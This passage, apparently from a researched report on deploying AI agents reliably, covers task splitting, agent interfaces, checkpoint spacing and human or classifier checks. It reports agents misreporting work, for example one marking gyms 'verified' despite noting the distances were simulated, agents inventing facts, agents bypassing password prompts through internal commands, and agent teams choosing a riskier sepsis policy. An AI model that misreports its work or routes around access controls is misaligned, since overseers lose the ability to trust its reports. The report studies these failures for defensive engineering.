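Moderate splitting did best, but the differences could be due to chance, since there were only 40 cases and none of the planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The pattern of errors is more informative. With one worker, 23 of 56 wrong results first went wrong at the choice of country. With five, only six of 46 did, but 39 first went wrong at the last decision, where a worker had to combine other workers' records. Santos writes that "fragmentation relocates rather than removes error," although the two middle arrangements did reduce the total to 34.

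Santos then replaced one worker's record with a false one in the correct format. The automatic checks tested format, citations and consistency, so they passed most of the false records, and later workers treated them as fact. Accuracy fell by roughly half or more in every coordinated arrangement. The single agent lost less accuracy, but partly because it had already written the rest of its answer when Santos changed the record.

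By contrast, the coordinated arrangements coped well when a worker timed out or a tool briefly failed, since the program could detect that something was missing and try again. MAKER discards doubtful answers because a missing answer is easier to deal with than a wrong one. The theory of agent networks so far mainly covers missing answers. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) works out when a network can fill them in, but assumes that every answer that arrives is correct.

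One of the timeout tests also suggests an alternative to splitting. When Santos forced the one-worker arrangement to start again, its accuracy rose from 72% to 88%, higher than any split arrangement, using about 2.9 times as many tokens. Santos attributes the gain to redoing the whole task and keeping a version that passed the checks. The finding was unplanned and comes from the same 40 cases, but a firm could easily test it before building a complicated pipeline.

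A conventional rule engine produced the correct answers for the study, so ordinary software could do this entire task once the facts were in a structured form. The study left out the part that needs a model, which is reading real invoices.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Lyzr, which sells agent software, makes much bolder claims. Its system splits up work on invoices, support tickets and contracts and has several models vote on each step. The paper reports that up to 13 votes cut the error rate from 5% to 3.4 per million, but it doesn't say how many steps were tested. Establishing such a low rate with 95% confidence would require almost 900,000 checked steps without an error.

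Another reason for doubt is that Patel and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of different model families. Under their formula for correlated errors, the error rate could then be as high as 0.4%, or 4,000 per million. They also acknowledge that voting fails when a task is ambiguous or requires knowledge that none of the models has.

### Random slips, shared misunderstandings and bad plans

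Splitting a task into small steps and voting on each one is very good at removing random errors. If a model usually gets a step right and its occasional errors are independent, a few extra votes can make errors as rare as the deployer wants, with modest extra computation. For these random errors, e in the formula for expected harm falls close to zero.

Voting does not remove systematic errors, because the model repeats them each time it sees the same case. It can also make them harder to notice. On a hard case, some of the model's answers are right, and the disagreement can serve as a warning, but a firm that keeps only the winning answer loses that warning. Firms should therefore record how close each vote was, although this will not reveal cases where every vote gave the same wrong answer.

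Using different models can help, since they often fail in different places. Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard steps in Checkers Jumping varied considerably between models. But models also fail on some of the same problems. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave the same questions to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong (5.2%), so no method that picks one of the models' answers could have scored above 94.8%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. But a standard statistical model based on how often pairs of models fail together predicted only about 2%. A firm that tests its models in pairs may overestimate the benefit of combining them.

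Voting on individual steps can't correct a bad plan. If a refund workflow contains last year's returns policy, agents can apply it perfectly at every step and agree in every vote, and the customer still gets the wrong amount. MAKER and LEAD avoided this problem because the right strategy was known in advance. A business has to test the plan separately, by running it on cases whose correct outcomes it already knows and comparing the final results.

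Some systematic errors have a simpler remedy than more votes or models. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that o4-mini would lose track of fewer checkers if each checker had its own number, or if the prompt numbered the cells of the board. They did not test this change, which would alter only how the puzzle is presented and keep the same model, plan and step size.

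## Building software and websites that agents can use reliably

Numbering the checkers would be a small change to the agent interface, which is what an agent uses to see and change software. Most agents use interfaces designed for people, and this mismatch, rather than the difficulty of the task, causes some of their mistakes. A firm that controls the software can often fix such mistakes without changing the model. It is less clear than it was in 2024 that this work is worth the money, because newer models handle ordinary screens much better.

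### Why software made for people trips agents

A person sees a web page's layout, colours and movement, but an agent gets a reduced version, which may be a screenshot, the page's underlying code, or a list of named buttons and fields. *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces* (Gao, 2026) distinguishes how a page looks from what its code specifies. If something looks like a button but the code doesn't identify it as one, an agent that reads the code may not know that it can click there. Names can also be ambiguous. If ten rows of a table each have a button named "Edit", a person can tell which row a button belongs to from its position, but an agent that reads only a list of names cannot.

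Agents can also miss information that is visible only some of the time. The options in a closed menu do not appear in a screenshot, and a notice that vanishes after a few seconds may be gone before the agent looks again. In Gao's tests, agents completed tasks involving these brief notices in only 10 of 27 attempts.

Giving an agent a web page's full code can be expensive. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) points out that a page's code can run to more than a million tokens. At that size, a 20-step task with GPT-4.1 would cost about $40. The model also has to process text that a person would skim past, and irrelevant text can make its answers worse.

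Command-line tools often give agents too little feedback. Many print nothing when they succeed, and a text-editing command that changes the wrong line may also print nothing.

These faults can produce wrong answers that look like ordinary ones. *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that had to count one programmer's changes to a project on GitLab, a site where developers share code. The changes were far down a long page. The agent scrolled until it had used all 15 of its steps, then answered that there were none. An agent with direct access to GitLab's data got the count with three lines of code.

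### Rules for an agent interface

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, designed an early interface for coding agents, and it still illustrates the main rules well.

| Problem | Rule | What SWE-agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Show the current state after every action | Displays the edited lines with their numbers, and how many lines lie above and below |
| Many commands with dozens of options | Offer a few well-named commands that each do a whole job | Replaces a range of lines with one "edit" command |
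| Output too long to read | Return only what the agent needs | Shows 100 lines of a file at a time, and asks for a narrower search if there are more than 50 matches |
| Mistakes that take effect at once | Validate before acting | Checks each edit for major errors, such as broken syntax, and discards it if it has any |
| Unhelpful errors | Explain what went wrong and what to do next | Shows the error with the code before and after the edit, and asks the agent to try again |

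The same rules apply outside programming. A shop's order system could refuse any refund larger than the price paid and return that price so the agent can correct the amount. But validation catches only mistakes that break a rule, so it would not stop a refund of a plausible amount to the wrong customer.

A mapping task shows how much the choice of commands can matter. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) had the same agent map countries by GDP, grouped into bands of equal width, using two releases of the mapping program QGIS.

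| | Before: QGIS 3.10 | After: QGIS 3.44 |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent makes the bands | Works out eleven bands and assembles them through a long chain of poorly documented commands | Gives a single, clearly described command the width of a band |
| Turns | 33 | 11 |
| Tokens read | 662,000 | 36,000 |
| Result | Failed | Succeeded |

### The first comparisons, from 2024

Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 bug-fixing tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench, changing only the interface. The model solved 11.0% of the tasks through an ordinary Linux command line and 18.0% through SWE-agent. Their introduction reports a larger gain of 10.7 points, but that figure compares SWE-agent with a command-line agent that had no worked example in its prompt. The gain is 7 points when both prompts include the example and 9 points when neither does.

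They also removed or altered one part of the interface at a time.

| Version of SWE-agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full version | 18.0% |
| No check on edits | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |

A difference of three points here is only nine tasks, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Text editors for people usually show search matches one at a time. When the agent had a search tool that worked this way, it went through every match, used up its budget, and did worse than with no search commands at all.

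The check on edits probably helped because agents found it hard to recover from their mistakes. An attempt to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but after one failed edit the chance fell to 57.2%. Part of that drop must be because some edits are harder than others.

In about half of the tasks that SWE-agent failed, it applied its edit successfully, but the new code did not fix the bug or fixed it too narrowly. An interface can do little to prevent such failures.

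Song and colleagues compared how GPT-4o performed on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, when it used a browser, the sites' programming interfaces (the commands a site offers to other software), or both.

| Access | GitLab | Shop administration | Forum | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser only | 12.8% | 22.0% | 10.4% | 14.8% |
| Programming interface only | 43.9% | 20.3% | 18.9% | 29.2% |
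| Both | 44.4% | 41.2% | 51.9% | 38.9% |

The programming interface helped most where it was most complete. GitLab's interface had 988 well-documented commands, while the forum's had only 18 and lacked basic functions such as voting on posts. Adding 13 more commands to the forum's interface doubled the success rate of agents using only that interface, from 9.4% to 18.9%.

Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4o, so these success rates are out of date. But later studies also found that missing commands can cancel the benefit of a programming interface.

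### Tests from autumn 2026

Gao studied the parts developers use to build web pages, such as menus and date pickers. The study compared 60 of them in plain HTML, the web's basic markup language, and in eight popular libraries of ready-made components. A mid-tier model completed 91% of the tasks with plain HTML and 68% to 87% with the libraries.

Gao then repaired faulty components in stages. Correcting the code so that it properly identified each control raised agents' success rate from 43% to 67%. Exposing the available choices and the current state as well raised it to 90%. These repairs did not require changing how the components looked. Across sixteen visual themes with the same underlying structure, agents that read the page's code succeeded 99.5% of the time.

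The resulting design system, Affora, helped agents use other people's software only where that software had a fault its rules covered. In one administration program, success rose from 23% to 64% for items behind labels that gave no clue to their contents, but fell from 93% to 90% for items that were already visible. On WebShop, a simulated shop, agents at first completed 9 of 117 attempts both with and without the rules. The shop hid its option buttons in a way Gao had not foreseen. After Gao added a rule for this, the agents completed 80 of 117.

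A firm should therefore observe where its own agents fail before it rebuilds anything. Gao also tested only small and mid-tier models, and a stronger model might have handled many of these faults without help.

In such studies, the designer of an interface usually also designs the test. *A Decade in a Day* avoids this weakness by using old releases of six desktop programs, whose developers had been trying to help people. Wu and colleagues kept the 255 tasks, the agent software and the automatic checker the same and changed only the release. The agents controlled each program through its commands for developers and did not use the screen.

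Agents did better with the newest release than with the oldest in all 12 combinations of program and model. With QGIS, the success rate rose from 33% to 65% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 41% to 69% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to commands that were easier to find and closer to what users wanted to do. Improvements made for people therefore often help agents too.

These percentages overstate how reliable the agents were, because a task counted as solved if any of three attempts passed. An agent with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt would score about 66%, but a firm that ran it once would have only a 30% chance of success.

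In every release, programs often let an agent change something without giving it an equally direct way to see the result. QGIS, for example, has a command that sets how the corner points of a shape look but none that reads the setting back. In 581 runs, the agent reported that it had finished but the saved file failed the check. Better commands for reading results would not have prevented all of these failures, since in 416 of the runs the agent had inspected its work independently and still missed the problem.

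Wu and colleagues also wrote a system that explores a program and builds new commands for it. Where the program allows, the system also builds matching commands that read the results. On 368 tasks in eight programs, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 68.5% with the developers' original commands and 74.5% with the new ones, using a quarter of the tokens. When the researchers told the agent not to use the reading commands, its success rate with the basic set of new commands fell from 72.3% to 60.3%. The system ran for 17 to 36 hours per program to build the commands.

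Writing instructions for agents takes less work than changing the software. In one of Gao's comparisons, agents completed 46 of 60 attempts without help, and all 60 with either a file of written guidance or the rebuilt interface. But Wu and colleagues found no consistent gain from giving agents a program's official documentation. Guidance written for a specific task may be more useful than a manual that covers everything.

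### A codebase arranged for agents

OpenAI reached a similar view of instructions when it organized a whole codebase around its coding agent, Codex. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team of three engineers, later seven, who started with nothing in August 2025 and let Codex write every line. Progress was slow at first because, according to Lopopolo, the agent's environment lacked the tools and structure it needed. The engineers therefore spent much of their time changing that environment.

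A team using Codex began with one large instruction file, but the file took up context needed for the task, and its rules went out of date. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents, and added automatic checks that those documents are current. Some decisions had existed only in chat threads or people's heads, where Codex could not access them, so the team moved them into the codebase.

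Codex can start a separate copy of the product for each change, operate it through a browser, and search its logs. Each layer of the code may depend only on certain others. Automatic checks reject code that breaks this rule, and the engineers included repair instructions in the error messages.

After five months the codebase had about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 sets of changes. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product. The team estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

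Those figures measure output. Lopopolo gives no defect rate and no comparison with a team using the same model in an ordinary codebase, so it is unclear how much of the speed came from the arrangement rather than the model. In *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, notes that the team's practices mostly keep the code maintainable, and that Lopopolo's account doesn't explain how the team verified that the product did what it should. Böckeler adds that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Lopopolo does describe Codex reproducing a bug and testing the fix in the running product, but doesn't say how often this works.

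Codex copied whatever patterns it found, including bad ones, so for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up the code. They later turned their preferences into written rules and had agents regularly check for violations.

Other firms would find this harder to copy, because most of them already have a codebase. Böckeler doubts that refitting an old one will always be worth the effort, and compares it to running a code checker for the first time and being overwhelmed by alerts. Lopopolo also warns against assuming the results will carry over without a similar investment.

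### Who would pay for a web built for agents

OpenAI paid for its changes and got the benefit. On the web, the person who uses an agent rarely owns the site it visits.

Lù and colleagues propose that websites offer a separate interface for agents, built to a shared standard. It would keep track of the agent's place on the site, send only the information the agent needs, and offer the same high-level actions everywhere. They did not build a prototype. Researchers would help write the standard, but each site's developers would have to build and maintain the interface. In return, agents would put less load on the site, and the owner could make them queue when it was busy. These benefits may not persuade owners whose sites earn money from people viewing their pages.

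*Building the Web for Agents* (Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2025) presents a smaller version of the idea that costs the site owner less. It introduces two HTML tags, one for the actions a page offers and one for the information an agent may see. The model runs on the user's computer or with a provider the user chooses, so the site does not pay for it. Sixteen developers built working applications with the tags at a three-day event. The tags are evidently easy to learn, but a short event cannot show whether the owners of large existing sites would add and maintain them.

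Several partial standards already exist. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives agents and outside services a common message format, but the services still differ. Lù and colleagues found that a GitHub tool for reading files required an owner and a repository, while the GitLab equivalent required a project number. Two newer options are llms.txt, a file of guidance that a site publishes for language models, and WebMCP, which lets a web page offer commands to an agent. In Gao's test of an imitation of WebMCP, agents completed all 55 attempts at tasks that its commands covered.

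None of these studies counts how many public sites have adopted a standard, so it is unclear how widely any of the standards had spread by late 2026. A firm's agent will probably encounter many pages designed only for people when it uses other companies' sites.

Whoever runs the agent can also build an interface on top of somebody else's software. In *Evolving Agent Interfaces*, Agashe, Yang and colleagues (2026) had one agent study a second agent's attempts at practice tasks and write new commands for the second agent to use. With the new commands, the small model Qwen3.8-27B's score on 108 difficult desktop tasks rose from 5.6% to 25.9%.

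Much of that gain seems to come from letting the model run code directly instead of working through a fixed set of screen actions. On the 92 tasks not used to choose the commands, the model solved 15 with code access alone and 22 with the new commands. A different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, solved 16 with a simple starter set of commands and 18 with the new ones. A difference of two tasks is too small to show that such an interface will still be useful after a firm changes its model.

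### The narrowing gap between screens and commands

SWE-agent's developers have since dropped most of what they designed. Their later *mini swe agent* has a core of about 100 lines of code and uses only an ordinary command line, yet it solves more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks checked by people. They write that much of the special tooling "is not needed at all" with more capable models. SWE-bench now uses this set-up to compare models. The Verified tasks differ from the 300 in the 2024 experiment, but a plain command line is clearly no longer the obstacle it was for GPT-4 Turbo.

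Agents have also become much better at using software through the screen. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5, using only the screen, with a score of 86.0% on a standard set of desktop tasks.

*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against building special interfaces. The paper tested a Gemini Flash model on four tasks from robotics and vision research, giving it either a graphical interface or text commands for the same operations.

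| Task | Text commands | Graphical interface |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a place in a 3D scene | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Finding a place by talking to a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| Marking an object in a 3D scan | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Marking objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 |

Each task was scored from 0 to 100 on its own measure. The two interfaces were never more than four points apart, and each scored higher on two tasks.

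Aggarwal and Welleck built the graphical interfaces for the agent, with features such as numbered exits and previews of each selection, so both sides of the comparison used interfaces prepared for it. The result suggests that whether an agent clicks or types matters little when both methods give it the same operations and information. It is weaker evidence that agents can manage with graphical interfaces that weren't designed for them.

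Results on ordinary software are more mixed. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested screen-only and command-line agents on the same 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs, with the same goals, starting files and checkers. The best screen-only agent completed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command-line agent 48.2%. After the researchers added missing commands, the command-line agent reached 69.3%. They used the test's own checkers to decide what to add, so a firm that had to guess which commands it would need might gain less.

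Commands can still be worth having when they no longer raise the success rate, because they may be more efficient. Aggarwal and Welleck expect capable agents to do equally well with either interface but accept that efficiency may differ.

### Which repairs will last

*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) calls today's agent interfaces "transitional mechanisms" because, in its view, developers will eventually redesign the software itself for machines. The history of SWE-agent suggests that some of these interfaces will also be temporary because models will improve enough to work without them. This fits Floridi's remark that a more capable machine needs less enveloping.

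How long a repair stays useful depends on the fault. A better model can read longer output, work out what an unlabelled icon does, and recover from a broken edit, so it may not need repairs for those problems. Showing 100 lines of a file at a time suited GPT-4 Turbo, but the same limit might slow down a model that can take in the whole file. However, no model can read a setting that the program never reveals, or respond to an error that the program never reports. Fixing these faults also helps people, so a firm can justify the work without guessing how fast models will improve.

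Validation also remains useful as models change. If the order system rejects every refund above the price paid, it removes that kind of overpayment, however good or bad the agent's model is. This holds only if the rule is correct and covers every way money can be paid out.

### When an agent leaves the prepared interface

Prepared interfaces rarely cover everything. Song and colleagues examined 100 WebArena tasks and found that half were impossible through the programming interface alone. When Wu and colleagues tested the design program FreeCAD, success fell from 96.8% with the original commands to 77.4% with the new ones, partly because the new ones lacked some operations. They also tested CLI-Anything, another system that generates commands, which had a success rate of only 17.4% across the eight programs. Missing commands caused nearly all of its failures.

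The usual remedy is to let the agent fall back on browsing the site's ordinary pages. On WebArena's forum tasks, this raised the success rate from 18.9% to 51.9%. But an agent with both options can choose the worse one. When Song's agent was asked for the email address of a project's most active contributor, it browsed until it ran out of steps, although a single command would have returned the answer.

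Unusual cases are the most likely to need the fallback to ordinary screens, where the agent loses the clear error messages and validation that made it reliable. Suppose prepared commands handle 95% of a firm's cases with a 1% error rate, and the agent handles the other 5% through ordinary screens with a 20% error rate. That 5% then produces just over half of all errors. A firm should record every time its agent leaves the prepared interface and count errors on each route separately.

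If the firm enforces the refund limit in the order system itself, the limit applies whichever route the agent takes. If only the agent's special command enforces it, an agent that opens the ordinary refund page can exceed the limit. Conversely, Lù and colleagues warn that an agent with direct access to a site's internal commands may bypass password prompts that protect the ordinary pages.

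## Placing checkpoints and choosing who checks

Validation would miss a plausible refund sent to the wrong customer. To catch it, a firm needs a checkpoint run by a person, a program or another model. Every checkpoint takes time, and a poor one catches very little, so the firm has to work out how much a check would help, how often to run it and who should do it.

### What a check is worth

Suppose an agent gets 90% of refunds right, which is odds of 9 to 1, and a checker passes 95% of right refunds and 20% of wrong ones. By Aksu's odds rule, described earlier, the check multiplies the odds by 95/20, or 4.75, to about 43 to 1, so 97.7% of the refunds that pass are right. A second, equally good checker multiplies the odds by 4.75 again if its mistakes are independent of the first one's.

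| Out of 1,000 refunds | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Pass one check | 855 | 20 | 97.7% |
| Pass a second, independent check | 812 | 4 | 99.5% |
| Pass a second check with the same blind spots | 855 | 20 | 97.7% |

Adding a second independent check lowers the escape rate (the share of the agent's errors that pass every check and take effect) from 20% to 4%. It also raises the number of good refunds held up from 45 to 88, and somebody has to deal with those. A second checker that makes exactly the same mistakes as the first costs as much as an independent one but changes neither number.

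Under this rule, letting through fewer bad refunds would improve the checker more than rejecting fewer good ones. The multiplier would double if the checker let through half as many bad refunds, but would rise only from 4.75 to 5 if it stopped rejecting good ones. A firm can measure both error rates by testing the checker on work already known to be right or wrong.

Retries can undermine a check. Many harnesses make the agent redo rejected work until something passes. Suppose the agent always gets one unusual kind of refund wrong, and the checker catches each wrong attempt 80% of the time. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts passes is 67%. A firm should cap the number of retries and then send the case to a person.

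### How far apart to place checks

Operators of supercomputers met the spacing problem long before agents existed. A long calculation saves its state from time to time so that a crash does not destroy all the work. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, set out the standard rule, which Young published in 1974 and Daly later refined:

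interval = √(2 × cost of a check × mean time between failures)

If a check takes 3 minutes and the system fails once every 6 hours, the best interval between checks is √(2 × 3 × 360), or about 46 minutes. Shorter intervals waste more time on checks, and longer ones waste more work when something fails. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, and the total waste is lowest when the time spent on checks equals the time lost to failures, which here is about 6.5% each.

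The rule assumes that the time between failures is long compared with the time a check takes, that failures occur randomly at a steady average rate, that the system detects them at once, and that the last saved state is sound. A crashing computer fits these assumptions fairly well, but an agent often does not, because it can make a mistake and keep running.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the rule for agents whose mistakes are found only at the next check. The agent then loses the whole interval of work instead of half of it, so the 2 drops out of the formula. With the same figures, the interval becomes √(3 × 360), or about 33 minutes. The exact formula gives 31 minutes.

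The interval between checks does not have to be precise. By the same formula, checks and repeated work add about 25% to the length of the job at 15 minutes, 20% at 33 minutes, 21% at 46 minutes and 43% at two hours. Because the formula takes a square root, a firm that underestimates its failure rate by a factor of four will set an interval only twice as long as it should be.

Zhao and colleagues tested the rule on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using chains of 16 arithmetic steps on which the model erred about 4.9% of the time per step. Without checks, it completed 51 of 100 chains correctly. The researchers used the error rate and the price of a check to decide in advance to check every four steps and return to the last accepted result after a rejection. This policy failed on one of 100 new chains and was the cheapest that met their reliability target.

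Checking was easy with arithmetic because a program could combine all the steps since the last check into a single formula. In an office, a reviewer usually has to read more when the agent has done more. Zhao and colleagues show that if the effort of a check grows in proportion to the work it covers, waiting saves no effort, and the best policy is to check every step.

Silent mistakes can also spoil the saved states. Aupy and colleagues modelled a ten-day job on a machine that had an error about every nine hours, discovered each one about 17 minutes later on average, and kept its last three saved states. When saving took ten minutes, the best interval between saves was about 100 minutes, and the risk of having no sound state to return to was 1 in 2,617. When saving took one minute, the best interval fell below 35 minutes and the risk rose to 1 in 2, because the three saved states covered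 much less time. The remedy is to check each state immediately before saving it. An agent's saved notes need the same check, or the agent may restart from notes that contain the mistake.

### Whether the failure rate changes during a run

Evenly spaced checks make sense if an agent is equally likely to fail at any point. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that this is roughly true. In data from the evaluation group METR, agents' success rates fell with task length about as they would if agents had a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, so one that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks will succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks. To succeed 99% of the time, an agent must stick to tasks about one-seventieth as long as those it completes half the time.

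In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded that the failure rate falls during a run. A new analysis had fitted curves that allow the rate to change, and for every model the fitted rate fell as tasks got longer. A deployer who accepted this would put more checks at the start of a run and fewer later.

But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, a possibility Ord raised in a 2025 footnote. Suppose an agent fails at 1% per minute on half its tasks and at 10% per minute on the other half. At first the average failure rate is 5.5% per minute. After 30 minutes, nearly all the runs that haven't failed are on easy tasks, and the average has dropped to 1.5%, although the rate on each task never changed.

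Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that more data of the same kind would not solve this problem. The curves METR and Ord fitted are compatible with a failure rate that rises within each task, however precisely those curves are measured. Repeating each task several times helps, but only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Researchers generally cannot check that assumption using data that record only the final result of each run.

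Zhao tested this assumption on two small open models and found that it didn't hold. Qwen3-8B was given a chain of simple sums. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got them all right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573. With gpt-oss-20b and chains of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 31.5 percentage points. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the effect. In every experiment, failures also built up faster in the second half of the chain on at least some problems, the opposite of a falling rate.

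These were arithmetic exercises, so they do not show how the failure rate changes when an agent does office work. A firm can measure this for its own agents by recording whether each run is still correct at a few fixed points. Until it has that data, a constant rate is a reasonable starting assumption.

A checkpoint may prevent some later mistakes, as well as catch earlier ones, if a fresh run continues from the verified result. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, the model's error rate returned to about the level of the first 24 steps. The fresh run may help only because it gives the model less to read.

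### Where mistakes enter

Wang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and trace each failure back to the first mistake that led to it. The typical first mistake came 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible only after another two-thirds of the run.

In 68 of the runs (72%), an observation or message contradicted the mistake before the run failed. In 41 of these, no agent mentioned the evidence, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

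An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the mistake. The agents usually changed their next action but kept the false belief, then went wrong again in a slightly different way. Restoring a saved state from just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated the mistake.

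The labels are uncertain because no person has yet checked a sample of them. Human annotators had already marked a decisive step in 88 of the runs, and Claude's starting point was within one step of the human-marked step in 59% of those runs, though the two labels mark slightly different things. Most of the runs came from two systems answering questions in a test environment, and almost none changed anything outside it.

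Still, the study gives good reason to put more checks near the beginning. In 13 runs the trouble started before any work began, usually because a managing agent gave its team a garbled version of the task. Comparing the instructions with the original request takes little effort at that point, and a check of the plan can follow. In another 25 runs the trouble started with an invented fact or result, or with a placeholder in place of a real value. A harness could prevent many of these errors by storing only facts that have a source.

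Checks also belong just before actions that are hard to reverse, since restoring an agent's notes does not reverse a payment. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to verify agents, suggests concentrating verification on the few risky stretches of a long plan, such as logins, file deletions and payments. The spacing formula still gives a useful upper limit on how long an agent should run unchecked between these points.

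### Programs and models as checkers

Ordinary programs need fewer resources than any other checker. They can run after every step, and fatigue doesn't affect them. *VReAct* (2026), a pilot study of an agent with a layer of such checks, argues that a few hundred lines of code are enough to change how an agent behaves on short tasks, without extra model calls. It describes the main benefit as the agent stopping for a stated reason, with better accuracy second.

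A program can only check what somebody has written a rule for. Claude judged that tests could have caught 21% of the failures in the 95 failed runs, while an independent model that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught 74%. It also judged that rechecking the agent's beliefs against its environment before the agent acted could have caught 43%.

These percentages are judgments about finished runs, since nobody reran the agents with the checks in place. Wang and colleagues also studied only failures, so their data cannot show how often a model acting as judge would reject good work. A judge that rejected everything would catch every failure but would be worthless by the odds rule.

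A model that checks another model's work should see the evidence. If it reads only the agent's summary, it will probably miss whatever the agent left out. Chen's study showed that the checker may also overlook the same things as the agent, even if the two models come from different companies. Where a program can check part of the work, a program and a model will usually work better together than two models.

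### People as checkers

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of people supervising machines, argues that automating an industrial process can make the problems with its human operators worse. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the first irony, that the operator's contribution becomes more crucial as the system becomes more advanced. Machines take over the routine work and leave people the unusual cases. People need practice to handle those cases, but the machine now does most of the work that used to provide it. People also need time to understand what the system has been doing before they can take over.

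Watching for rare faults is hard. A later summary, also called *Ironies of automation* (2020), quotes Bainbridge's warning that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Someone reviewing an agent that is right 99% of the time is in much the same position.

Reviewers may also have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar problem, "approval fatigue", among users of its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, and people who clicked "approve" many times stopped paying close attention.

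Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that rate alone proves little. The company therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw a permission request for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

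| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

By the odds rule, a tester's approval multiplied the odds that a command was safe by at most 1.16, while the classifier's approval multiplied them by at most 9.1. These are upper limits because they assume that neither ever blocked a safe command, and Anthropic doesn't report how often either did. The testers also got worse with repetition, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

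The table also shows that a second check can add little. Testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those that it missed. Some commands were evidently hard for both to recognize as dangerous. If their mistakes had been independent, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but they caught only six.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the classifier the default. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. They were also not working on their own code, which they might have guarded more carefully. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose which to use, so the two groups may have been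 doing different work. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

People seem to review more carefully when there is something substantial to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of those plans may be rejected because the user prefers another approach, not because the user caught a mistake. But plans come early, when many of the mistakes in the 95-run study began, and there are far fewer of them to read. A firm with limited time for review would do better to use it on plans than on individual commands.

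Too many requests can also lead people to remove the check. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. These requests are rarer and follow a sign of trouble, so users have more reason to read them.

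### When a team of agents shares the work

Some firms split a job among several agents and have them check one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but doing both was impossible.

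Teams of agents built software that caught a smaller share of cases than software built by single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview (the strongest model in the study), 36 points with Opus 4.7, and five points or less with two weaker models. Because the goals conflicted, catching fewer cases also made the system cheaper. The teams therefore made a more dangerous choice than the same model made alone, rather than simply doing worse work.

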